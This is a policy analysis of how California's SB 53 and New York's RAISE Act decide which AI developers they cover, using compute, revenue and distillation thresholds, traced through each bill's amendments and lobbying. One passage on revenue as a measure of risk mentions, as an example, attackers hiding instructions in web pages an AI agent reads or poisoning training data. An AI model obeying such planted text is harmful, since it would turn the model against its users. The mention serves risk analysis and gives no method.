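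The authors thought monetary cost was hard to calibrate across developers and that compute might still be the best of the cost-level measures. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarized this as compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, which makes the endorsement sound broader than it was.

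Two companies can pay very different prices for the same training run, so a test of actual spending might cover only one of them. SB 1047 avoided this problem by pricing everyone's computing at the average market rate. The chapter does not discuss that solution, and it describes the bill as using a $100 million cost threshold without mentioning the compute test that went with it.

### The warning about developer-level tests

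Bommasani and colleagues were more negative about measuring the company, writing that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape." A test of company size may miss important developers, because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as head count. The same test may cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because it may not separate their AI work from the rest of their business.

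The experts warned only against "customary" measures that take no account of how the AI industry works. That leaves room for a developer-level test designed for AI, such as a company's total spending on training compute, though they did not propose one. Their examples concern head count, but revenue is just as customary, and they mention the two together when they discuss exemptions for small businesses.

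Combining a revenue test with a compute test avoids covering big firms that train no large models. However, a small developer that met the compute threshold could still be exempt because its revenue was too low.

The authors' warning is compatible with their advice about protecting start-ups, because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is but can be a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford to comply. A law that exempts small developers based on revenue may therefore exempt some with dangerous models. The chapter contains no guidance on how to weigh that risk against the cost of compliance, which left legislators and trade groups room to disagree when they cited it in the debate over SB 53.

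### What changed after the draft

The Working Group received more than 60 submissions on its March draft, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that the final report incorporated public feedback. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws. Some still considered them necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group moved towards the critics by strengthening its case against relying on compute alone and adding points about distillation and more efficient training. It also noted that lawmakers might need to give different duties to a model's original developer and to someone who modifies it. SB 1047's fine-tuning rules had tried to solve the same problem.

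The draft already included the preference for compute over developer-level tests. Arnold and Bernardo endorsed that preference in April, provided that lawmakers combined compute with other measures.

They pressed the group hardest on updating thresholds, which they called perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. SB 1047's final draft let an agency change the compute figures, so they were wrong to say that its thresholds could be updated only for inflation. But they were right that updating matters, because a threshold can come to cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. They suggested regular reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency could not stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots.

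The final report put more emphasis on updating thresholds and advised lawmakers to allow changes to what a threshold measures as well as to its number. Its example was the EU AI Act, which lets regulators consider a model's energy use, test results or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

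Arnold and Bernardo had also asked the group to recommend tiered requirements, with lighter duties for smaller developers. The group did not add that recommendation to its chapter, but SB 53 adopted two tiers in September.

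## How did SB 53 arrive at two tiers of developer?

Between February and September 2025, SB 53 had five different tests for which developers it covered. It began as a bill to protect whistleblowers, with a test based on computing cost. Its last set of amendments, a week before the Assembly's final vote, introduced the two tiers.

### The whistleblower bill

At first, SB 53 only protected people who reported severe risks from AI models and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the bill that a database of AI laws collected on 5 March, defines a "developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model using computing worth at least $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The bill set no minimum number of computing operations.

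Wiener had kept only one half of SB 1047's test. SB 53 also reused some of the earlier bill's text. Its definition of "employee" still mentioned "covered models and covered model derivatives", terms from SB 1047 that SB 53 never defined.

Without the compute condition, the early version of SB 53 would have covered somewhat smaller models than SB 1047 at 2024 prices. At $2 an hour for an H100, and at the useful speed assumed for SB 1047, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for SB 1047 to have covered the model. Like SB 1047, the early SB 53 would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper. It did not say which date's market price to use, whereas SB 1047 used the price at the start of training.

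These details mattered little, because a covered company mainly had to refrain from punishing whistleblowers, tell workers their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) still described a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute when it analysed the 27 March version. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), before it had considered any duty to publish safety plans.

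### Compute alone, then compute and revenue

Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. The new version required a "large developer" to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. It defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of company size. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that it had no dollar threshold.

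Wiener and the bill's sponsors argued that a compute threshold alone would exclude small companies. According to a proposed legislative finding, the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. In their letter, the sponsors promised "no burden on smaller companies". Both claims would become less true as the price of computing fell.

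If a developer had one model above the threshold, the bill also covered its other foundation models. A company with a flagship trained on 2 × 10^26 operations and a small model trained on 10^24 would have had to include the small one in its protocol or explain why it posed no material catastrophic risk. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the burden of providing this explanation. They also complained that the bill treated every big foundation model as a "frontier" model without defining the term.

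On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) announced that Wiener had agreed to a second condition. A large developer would need more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year as well as a model above 10^26 operations. The committee said the change would spare smaller start-ups. It took the $100 million figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the Working Group's doubts about compute, although the group had warned against the usual measures of company size in the same chapter of its report.

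The amendments deleted the finding that compute alone captured only rich developers. They also added a rule that the compute total would include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run.

Trade groups' letters from July show how quickly the definition was changing. The Chamber of Progress attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was no longer in the July text, even though its letter cited section numbers from that text. The California Chamber's coalition knew the cost test was gone and warned Wiener not to bring it back as a fallback. The coalition wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk and disregard its developer's size, so the revenue test took the bill further from what the coalition had asked for.

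### What September narrowed and widened

SB 53's revenue threshold rose to $500 million before the bill had two tiers. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the amended version appeared on 2 September. In its floor analysis of that version, the California Legislature (2025) describes a single class of large developer, with more than $500 million in revenue, and says the attorney general could still redefine the class by regulation from 2027.

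The two tiers were added three days later. The floor analysis of the 5 September version (California Legislature, 2025) lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among "recent amendments", which could wrongly suggest that both changes happened on the same day.

Under the 5 September version, developers that met only the compute test had basic duties, and those that also had more than $500 million in revenue had all the duties. The two September versions had opposite effects on companies between the old and new revenue thresholds and on companies below both. Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost each of them about $278 million at $2 a chip-hour.

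| Version of SB 53 | Company with $50 million in revenue | Company with $300 million | Company with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Whistleblower duties | Whistleblower duties | Whistleblower duties |
| 8 July | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| 17 July | None | All duties | All duties |
| 2 September | None | None | All duties |
| 5 September, as signed | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

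The last amendments brought the company with $50 million in revenue back into the bill, which had not covered it since mid-July. The company with $300 million lost its duties on 2 September and regained the lighter ones on 5 September. By the end, lawmakers had also narrowed "all duties" by removing the yearly audits planned from 2030, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

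The September amendments also narrowed the bill by dropping a covered developer's smaller models. The framework, the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents now apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they no longer cover a developer's 10^24-operation model.

The whistleblower rules are an exception because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model" of a frontier developer. A safety employee who reports a grave danger from one of the company's smaller models can therefore still be protected, though the company is only "encouraged" to report incidents involving those models.

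The 5 September amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change the definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology gives yearly advice on them, and only the Legislature can make changes.

### How the enacted definitions work

In the signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute threshold applies only to foundation models. Revenue matters only if the developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above that threshold.

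A model trained only on protein sequences to predict only protein shapes would probably not count as a foundation model, however much compute it used. The early version of the bill had also required self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels. The enacted definition drops that condition, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by switching training methods.

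The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. Successive updates also add up, so a base model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after two updates of 2 × 10^25 each, even though no single run reached it.

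The clause leaves some of the counting to the developer's judgment. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate a model's trial answers and to adjust the model afterwards. "Computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include both, but the text is not explicit. It does not mention knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs, so the natural reading excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

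**Fine-tuning someone else's model.** Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $50,000 adapting it. This does not appear to make the company a "frontier developer," even though more than 10^26 operations went into the adapted model. The definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

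On that reading, a company that modifies another's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have made it responsible at 3 × 10^25 operations, if the work also cost more than $10 million. SB 53 is therefore much less demanding for people who adapt open models, and it has no separate fine-tuning threshold. The reading is less certain when a company adds a large training run to another developer's model, because the clause on counting operations includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out.

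A person can become a frontier developer by having "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A half-trained model may have used only a few times 10^25 operations, so the words "intends to use" are needed to cover its developer before the model reaches the threshold. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day. Early coverage matters for whistleblower protection and incident reports, but the transparency report is not due until the company makes the model available to others.

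Outsiders cannot easily check what a company intends. A company that plans for 9 × 10^25 operations and later extends the run becomes covered when its plan changes, and that change may leave no public trace. The definition also does not specify whether a company that abandons a large run halfway remains a frontier developer. A company that has completed a frontier model remains one because "has trained" has no time limit, though most of its duties concern only its frontier models.

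The revenue test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue and a parent company with $400 million from selling furniture would count as having $600 million, enough for the upper tier. The mid-July version had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have stayed below the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. A minority investor without control would not count as an affiliate.

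The law combines affiliates' revenue but does not expressly combine their compute. Two subsidiaries of one company could split a model's training so that each uses less than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading of the law, neither would have used enough to be a frontier developer. Courts must interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, though, so a judge might well reject such an arrangement.

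The revenue test counts a developer's gross revenue from the previous calendar year across all its business, not just AI products or sales in California. A frontier developer that earned $200 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 stays in the lower tier until the end of 2026 and moves up on 1 January 2027. Its models may become widely used before then. The advantage of the delay is that the company can work out its tier from a completed year instead of forecasting its sales.

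### What each tier must do

The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that SB 53 "primarily" places requirements on large frontier developers, and the law's division of duties supports this.

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
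| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Seven basic items | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under the framework |
| Risk from the company's own internal use of a model | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
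| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | The same, and none about its compliance with its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered safety employees; yearly or posted notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates |
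| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The report that lower-tier developers must publish contains almost nothing about danger. A developer does not have to say, for example, whether anyone tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. If it only uses the model internally, it does not have to publish even this basic report. A large frontier developer that only uses its model internally must still send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

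The lower tier is also weaker in enforcement, as the last row of the table shows. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it sets none for a smaller developer that fails to publish its report or hides an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties. The act's duties add to those in other laws, which might provide a remedy, and whistleblowers can sue a developer in either tier. Still, the state has little direct means of enforcing the obligations that applied to smaller developers when the 5 September amendments brought them back into the bill.

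The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this arrangement puts stricter obligations on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for every developer above the compute threshold. Differences in resources explain the difference in paperwork better than the difference in penalties, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations also has the resources to publish seven facts about its model.

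### Who asked for the changes

Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. After the first draft and the governor's report, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions, according to a Politico report cited in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation of the late amendments. Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had also talked with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm.

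Anthropic later endorsed the bill. In its letter, the company praised the bill's focus on large companies building the most powerful models and its "exemptions for smaller companies". It argued that without the bill, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. The bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed. Wiener now had the support of a company that the law would bind, which he had never quite obtained for SB 1047.

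By the committee hearing on 11 September, the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed the bill. The California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter, but it did not list OpenAI, Meta, Google or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on either side. Those four may still have lobbied in private or through a trade group.

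San Francisco Public Press also cites a Rolling Stone report that "the company", apparently Andreessen Horowitz, had worked to weaken SB 53. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned to weaken New York's RAISE Act. This is evidence of their general approach to state regulation, but it does not connect either of them to a particular change in SB 53's trigger.

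Several of the September changes match published requests. In July the California Chamber's coalition complained that the bill did not define frontier models and objected to the attorney general's power to redraw the law's scope. The final text defined frontier models and removed that power. The coalition also objected to counting contractors as "employees" in the whistleblower rules, but it suggested a separate term that would still have covered them. The final text went further and left contractors out. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers might do by revealing trade secrets.

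The coalition did not ask for a higher revenue threshold in its published letters. In September it was still arguing that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and it complained that small companies with dangerous models would escape. It wrote that SB 53 covered models above the compute threshold "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That was true of the framework requirement, but the coalition overlooked the basic duties that the same amendments had just given to smaller developers.

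The public record does not show who sought the $500 million figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said only that lawmakers had made the increase, along with a dozen other changes, "to address opposition concerns". The floor analysis of the 2 September version repeated the argument about protecting start-ups that the committee had used in July to justify the $100 million figure, but did not explain the fivefold increase. Anthropic is the acknowledged source of the $100 million figure, but no published source links the company to the increase.

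Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff under an exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so. The newspaper's account describes bargaining between Wiener and the industry, and describes no role for the governor's office.

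The committee approved the final version by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September with the $500 million threshold unchanged.

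## Why add a revenue test, and do the arguments for it hold?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a revenue test in SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups. Others who favoured judging companies by their size argued more broadly that the best-resourced companies build the riskiest models, that a company's finances are easier to track than its training runs, and that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves.

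The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the revenue test. In letters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size". The Chamber represents employers across the state's economy, while the other two are technology groups whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, which all earn far more than $500 million a year. Those companies had a commercial reason to dislike a test that exempts smaller rivals, though the groups' objection may still be right.

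### Two proposals from July 2025

The revenue test came from Anthropic's policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025). Anthropic wanted lawmakers to identify frontier models by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending, and to exempt smaller developers. As examples of cut-offs it had discussed internally, it gave annual revenue of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or capital. It asked start-ups for their views and said lawmakers should review the figures periodically.

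Anthropic may have meant the revenue and investment tests as two options for lawmakers to choose between, or as two ways for a company to become covered. Of the two, SB 53 used only revenue. If Anthropic meant that either test should be enough to cover a company, the bill left out the one that would have covered a laboratory with huge investment and few customers.

On the same day, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a longer argument that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses. Dean Ball had joined the White House's science policy office by the time the paper appeared, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI R&D in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend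 that much in the current one.

The Carnegie paper explicitly presents its wording as only an illustration, but the choice of spending over revenue matters. The Carnegie trigger would cover a laboratory that has trained a frontier model, sells almost nothing and spends $1.2 billion a year on R&D, while SB 53 would put it in the lower tier. A software company that has $3 billion in revenue, has trained one frontier model and spends $300 million a year on AI research would escape the Carnegie trigger but fall in SB 53's upper tier. The paper is therefore good support for a test based on the company, but weaker support for one based on its revenue.

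### The burden on small companies

Much of the work of writing a risk framework is the same for a small company as for a large one. The committee gave no cost estimate when it proposed the revenue test, but if compliance cost $2 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.04 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that exempting small companies would reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. They said it would also let the government focus its scarce technical staff on frontier companies, of which they estimated there were five to ten in the United States.

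But comparing the $2 million with revenue overstates the hardship. Every company that the revenue test exempts has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs about $139 million in computing at $2 a chip-hour. The $2 million is about 1.4 percent of that cost. A start-up whose investors will pay for that run can probably afford the paperwork.

The argument gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. At 50 cents a chip-hour, the same run costs about $35 million, and many more companies could afford it. Ball and Ramakrishnan described this as perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute threshold. SB 1047 addressed it with a $100 million cost test, which would have exempted any model that cost less to train, whether a start-up or Google had trained it. A revenue test is clearly better for a law meant to spare small companies, because it gives the start-up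 lighter duties and leaves Google fully covered.

The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, also complained about the burden on start-ups. But in the same letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July, the group asked for a threshold based on a model's capabilities, setting and uses. That threshold could easily cover a start-up with a very capable model.

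### Who builds the dangerous models

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of small companies in general, but the companies that the revenue test exempts have already met the compute threshold, and their low revenue is weak evidence of what their models can do.

DeepSeek, the trade groups' counterexample, is a poor example of what a revenue test would miss. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold. SB 53 would therefore have missed the model regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. The example counts against the compute test, which the trade groups also disliked.

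Revenue is easier to defend as a rough measure of how many people depend on a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared a widely used AI system to a large bank, whose failure spreads to everyone who relies on it. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent reads, or plant text in the training data that makes a model malfunction later. An attack on a model used by hundreds of millions of people and businesses could do severe damage, even if the model has no unusual ability to cause harm.

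Revenue is a much less useful measure of the risk of misuse, which SB 53 was also written to address. A single customer could turn a model into a weapon, and a company that gives its model away can have millions of users and no sales. The trade groups' objection is strongest here, because two developers with equally capable models may pose the same danger even if one earns a hundred times as much as the other.

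### Is revenue easy to check?

Counting training compute requires many decisions that a law may not have settled. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked, for example, how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy. Suppose a run should take 9 × 10^25 operations, but a failure forces the company to repeat 1.5 × 10^25 of them. The chips then perform 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, and the model crosses the threshold only if the repeated ones count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked about the compute used to generate artificial training text, and about models that might one day keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below it.

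A company's finances raise fewer new questions, because accountants have long had rules for counting revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan also thought that legislators without technical training could follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. They expected the firms at the frontier, and their spending, to change more slowly than the technology. They acknowledged that a developer might split its spending among several companies to avoid a threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

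SB 53 provides only part of this benefit, because a company still has to count the computing operations used to train its models to learn whether it is a frontier developer at all.

Outsiders may also struggle to check a private company's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) relied on figures Bloomberg took from documents it had seen, because Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. The headline figure was a run rate, which projects a year's revenue from a short recent period, whereas SB 53 uses the company's revenue from the previous calendar year.

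A fast-growing laboratory's revenue for the previous year can be far below its current run rate. Anthropic put its own run rate at about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. If another company's run rate climbed steadily from zero to $1 billion over one year, its revenue for that year would be about $500 million, which does not exceed SB 53's threshold, and less if most of the growth came late. The company would then stay in the lower tier for all of the next year, even if it grew as fast as Anthropic did in 2025. The Carnegie trigger would reduce this delay by also counting what a company plans to spend in the current year.

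The delay no longer matters for Anthropic, but it matters for the next company to grow as quickly as Anthropic did. Axios reported that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $500 million roughly every four days.

### Risk from what a company does

Some of the risks that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information.

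They thought AI developers were more like banks than drug makers, because a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them. Once a drug is on the shelf, its maker can do little to make that batch more dangerous, so regulators can approve the product. Bad management at a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

SB 53 follows this reasoning in places. A large frontier developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity, its internal governance and how it handles risks from using its own models. But the September amendments limited the framework to models above the compute threshold, which removed part of the advantage of regulating the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months and was probably trained with fewer than 10^26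 operations. If their guess is right, OpenAI's framework does not have to cover o3-mini, regardless of the company's revenue.

The argument from conduct also doesn't explain why revenue should decide who has these duties. A company with $50 million in revenue can lose its secrets too, and may have fewer people guarding them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a law could place duties on a whole company once it had trained a single model with 10^26 operations, which they called a possible "sensible, intermediate step". Such a law would apply to developers regardless of revenue, as SB 53 did for about a week in July before the committee added the revenue test.

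The trade groups stressed that other companies routinely adapt a developer's models, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. They argued that the original developer should not have to answer for models that unrelated parties have substantially changed. This complaint is fair, but it would apply equally to a law with no revenue test.

### What the trade groups wanted instead

The trade groups' alternative changed over time. In April 2024, the Chamber opposed SB 1047 because it regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", according to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024). By August, a coalition argued in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that the bill should define covered models by capability instead of computing power and cost. Unlike a test based on applications, a capability test can cover a model that nobody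 has used yet.

In July 2025 the three groups asked Wiener to concentrate on models whose advanced capabilities posed new and severe risks. They wanted the bill to adopt the Working Group's idea of "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. They also suggested that the bill could allow for future national or international benchmarks for measuring capabilities. In September they asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models". BSA, a software industry group, still preferred to focus on how models are used, and objected in August that the bill did not distinguish high-risk uses from low-risk ones.

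None of this gave the Legislature a trigger it could have put into the bill. The three groups named no test or passing score, and the governor's experts did not think the kind of benchmarks the groups hoped for were ready for use in law yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued against such a trigger even if better tests appear, because a company that comes under the law by finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look. Discouraging these tests would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers to run them. Dangerous tendencies may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A disclosure law exists largely to find out which models are dangerous, so it makes little sense to require that knowledge before the law applies. They were still open to a cautious rule covering any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

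This is a good argument against a law based only on capability, but it does not justify the revenue test, because lawmakers could have kept the compute threshold and required every developer above it to publish its risk assessments. That would be one way to create the framework for "all frontier models" that the trade groups wanted, although their letters did not propose it in those terms.

### The half of the warning that SB 53 does not meet

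The trade groups' September letter quoted the warning from Bommasani and colleagues about tests of company size. Half of that warning concerns huge firms that are only experimenting with AI, and SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its compute test leaves those firms out. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have full duties because of its grocery sales, but it would be doing more than experimenting, and it could afford to comply.

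The law does much less about capable small developers, because only revenue can move them into the upper tier, regardless of their test results, number of users or incidents.

Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) defends the bill as an application of the Working Group's advice. It quotes the group's view that transparency about risk assessments before release is "vital", partly because the results are early signs of how a model may affect society. That reason also applies to a frontier model from a company with $50 million in revenue, but the bill does not require such a company to publish any assessment.

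The drafters knew about the gap. In a finding in the signed text, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature acknowledges that models from companies that are smaller or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The July version went further by directing the attorney general to send the Legislature a proposal if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but it barred the attorney general from adding them to the law without the Legislature's approval.

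The trade groups saw a "tension at the heart of the bill" because the attorney general could respond to new evidence about high-revenue developers but not about low-revenue ones. They wanted a more adaptable law, but they also objected to giving the attorney general unchecked power over its scope. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. This uncertainty was about those developers, but SB 53's lower tier can also include a company that has reached the frontier and does not yet have customers.

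Leaving the problem to later legislation is defensible while few such companies exist. It keeps a major decision with elected lawmakers and avoids imposing costs for a danger that may never appear. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a favourable commentary, argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as new firms become more capable.

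The weakness is that lawmakers would need evidence of the danger, and these companies do not have to publish the assessments most likely to provide it. The state might learn of a problem from a whistleblower, or from an incident report after something had gone wrong. A new law would then take time. SB 53 took almost nine months to go from introduction to signature, and another three to take effect.

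## How and why did New York replace its spending test with California's revenue test?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, a month before California lawmakers added a revenue test to SB 53. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, used SB 1047's combined compute and cost test and added a test for models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, only after lawmakers had agreed to replace nearly all of its text with SB 53's.

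### What the legislature passed

The version that both houses approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A smaller model produced from one of these by knowledge distillation also qualified if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Neither test was limited to foundation models, so a large enough system that only predicted protein shapes could have met the first.

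"Compute cost" meant what the computing used in a model's final training run would cost at the average published price of cloud compute in the United States when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of this cost. As with SB 1047, if computing had become cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to qualify.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. For most companies, the spending total added no further requirement, because a company that had trained a model with 10^26 operations for over $100 million had already met it with that one model. The total mattered only for a company whose frontier models all came from distillation. If each model cost $8 million to train, the company would have become a large developer with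 its thirteenth, when its total reached $104 million.

A company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer in the seller's place, even if it had never trained a model itself. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt only for their academic research, so training a frontier model for a commercial product would not have been exempt. The act also applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which would include the model behind any popular chatbot.

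### The distillation test

The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model trains on examples paired with the right answers, which here come from the larger model. The larger model could belong to another company, but it had to meet both the compute test and the $100 million cost test. A small model that learned only a fraction of the larger one's abilities would not have qualified.

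In an article for the AI news site Transformer about Hochul's plan to copy SB 53, the journalist Issie Lapowsky explained that the test was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models this way. When Hochul proposed removing the test, one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained, "They just let China off the hook."

That complaint overstates what the clause could do. At $2 a chip-hour, training the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 would have cost about $4.6 million, slightly less than the clause's $5 million minimum. A slightly higher hourly price would have put it over the minimum, but DeepSeek would still have needed to spend more than $100 million in total on such models to become a large developer. New York would also have had to show that DeepSeek had learned from a big enough model. Copying GPT-4 would not have counted, because training GPT-4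 probably took only a fifth of the threshold amount of compute.

The clause would have made more difference to the companies that build the biggest models. They often sell a smaller, cheaper model alongside their flagship, and the flagship would already have made them large developers. Suppose a company spent $300 million on a flagship and $8 million on distilling a small model that performed nearly as well. The small model would have needed its own safeguards and tests before release, even though its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53's framework requirement does not extend to such a model. The RAISE Act's first version would have covered o3-mini if OpenAI distilled it from a large enough model and spent enough doing so.

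### What changed between March and June

In the first print of the bill, which the New York State Senate published on 27 March 2025, the $5 million figure was in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. Every model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, however little the distillation cost. The Senate's copy of the March Assembly bill defines a frontier model the same way. Lawmakers then amended the bill twice in June.

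| Provision | 27 March | Early June (print A) | 9 June (print B), as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Frontier model at any cost | Same | Frontier model if it cost over $5 million |
| Large developer | Trained one frontier model costing over $5 million; spent over $100 million in total on frontier models | Same | Trained one frontier model; spent over $100 million in total on frontier models |
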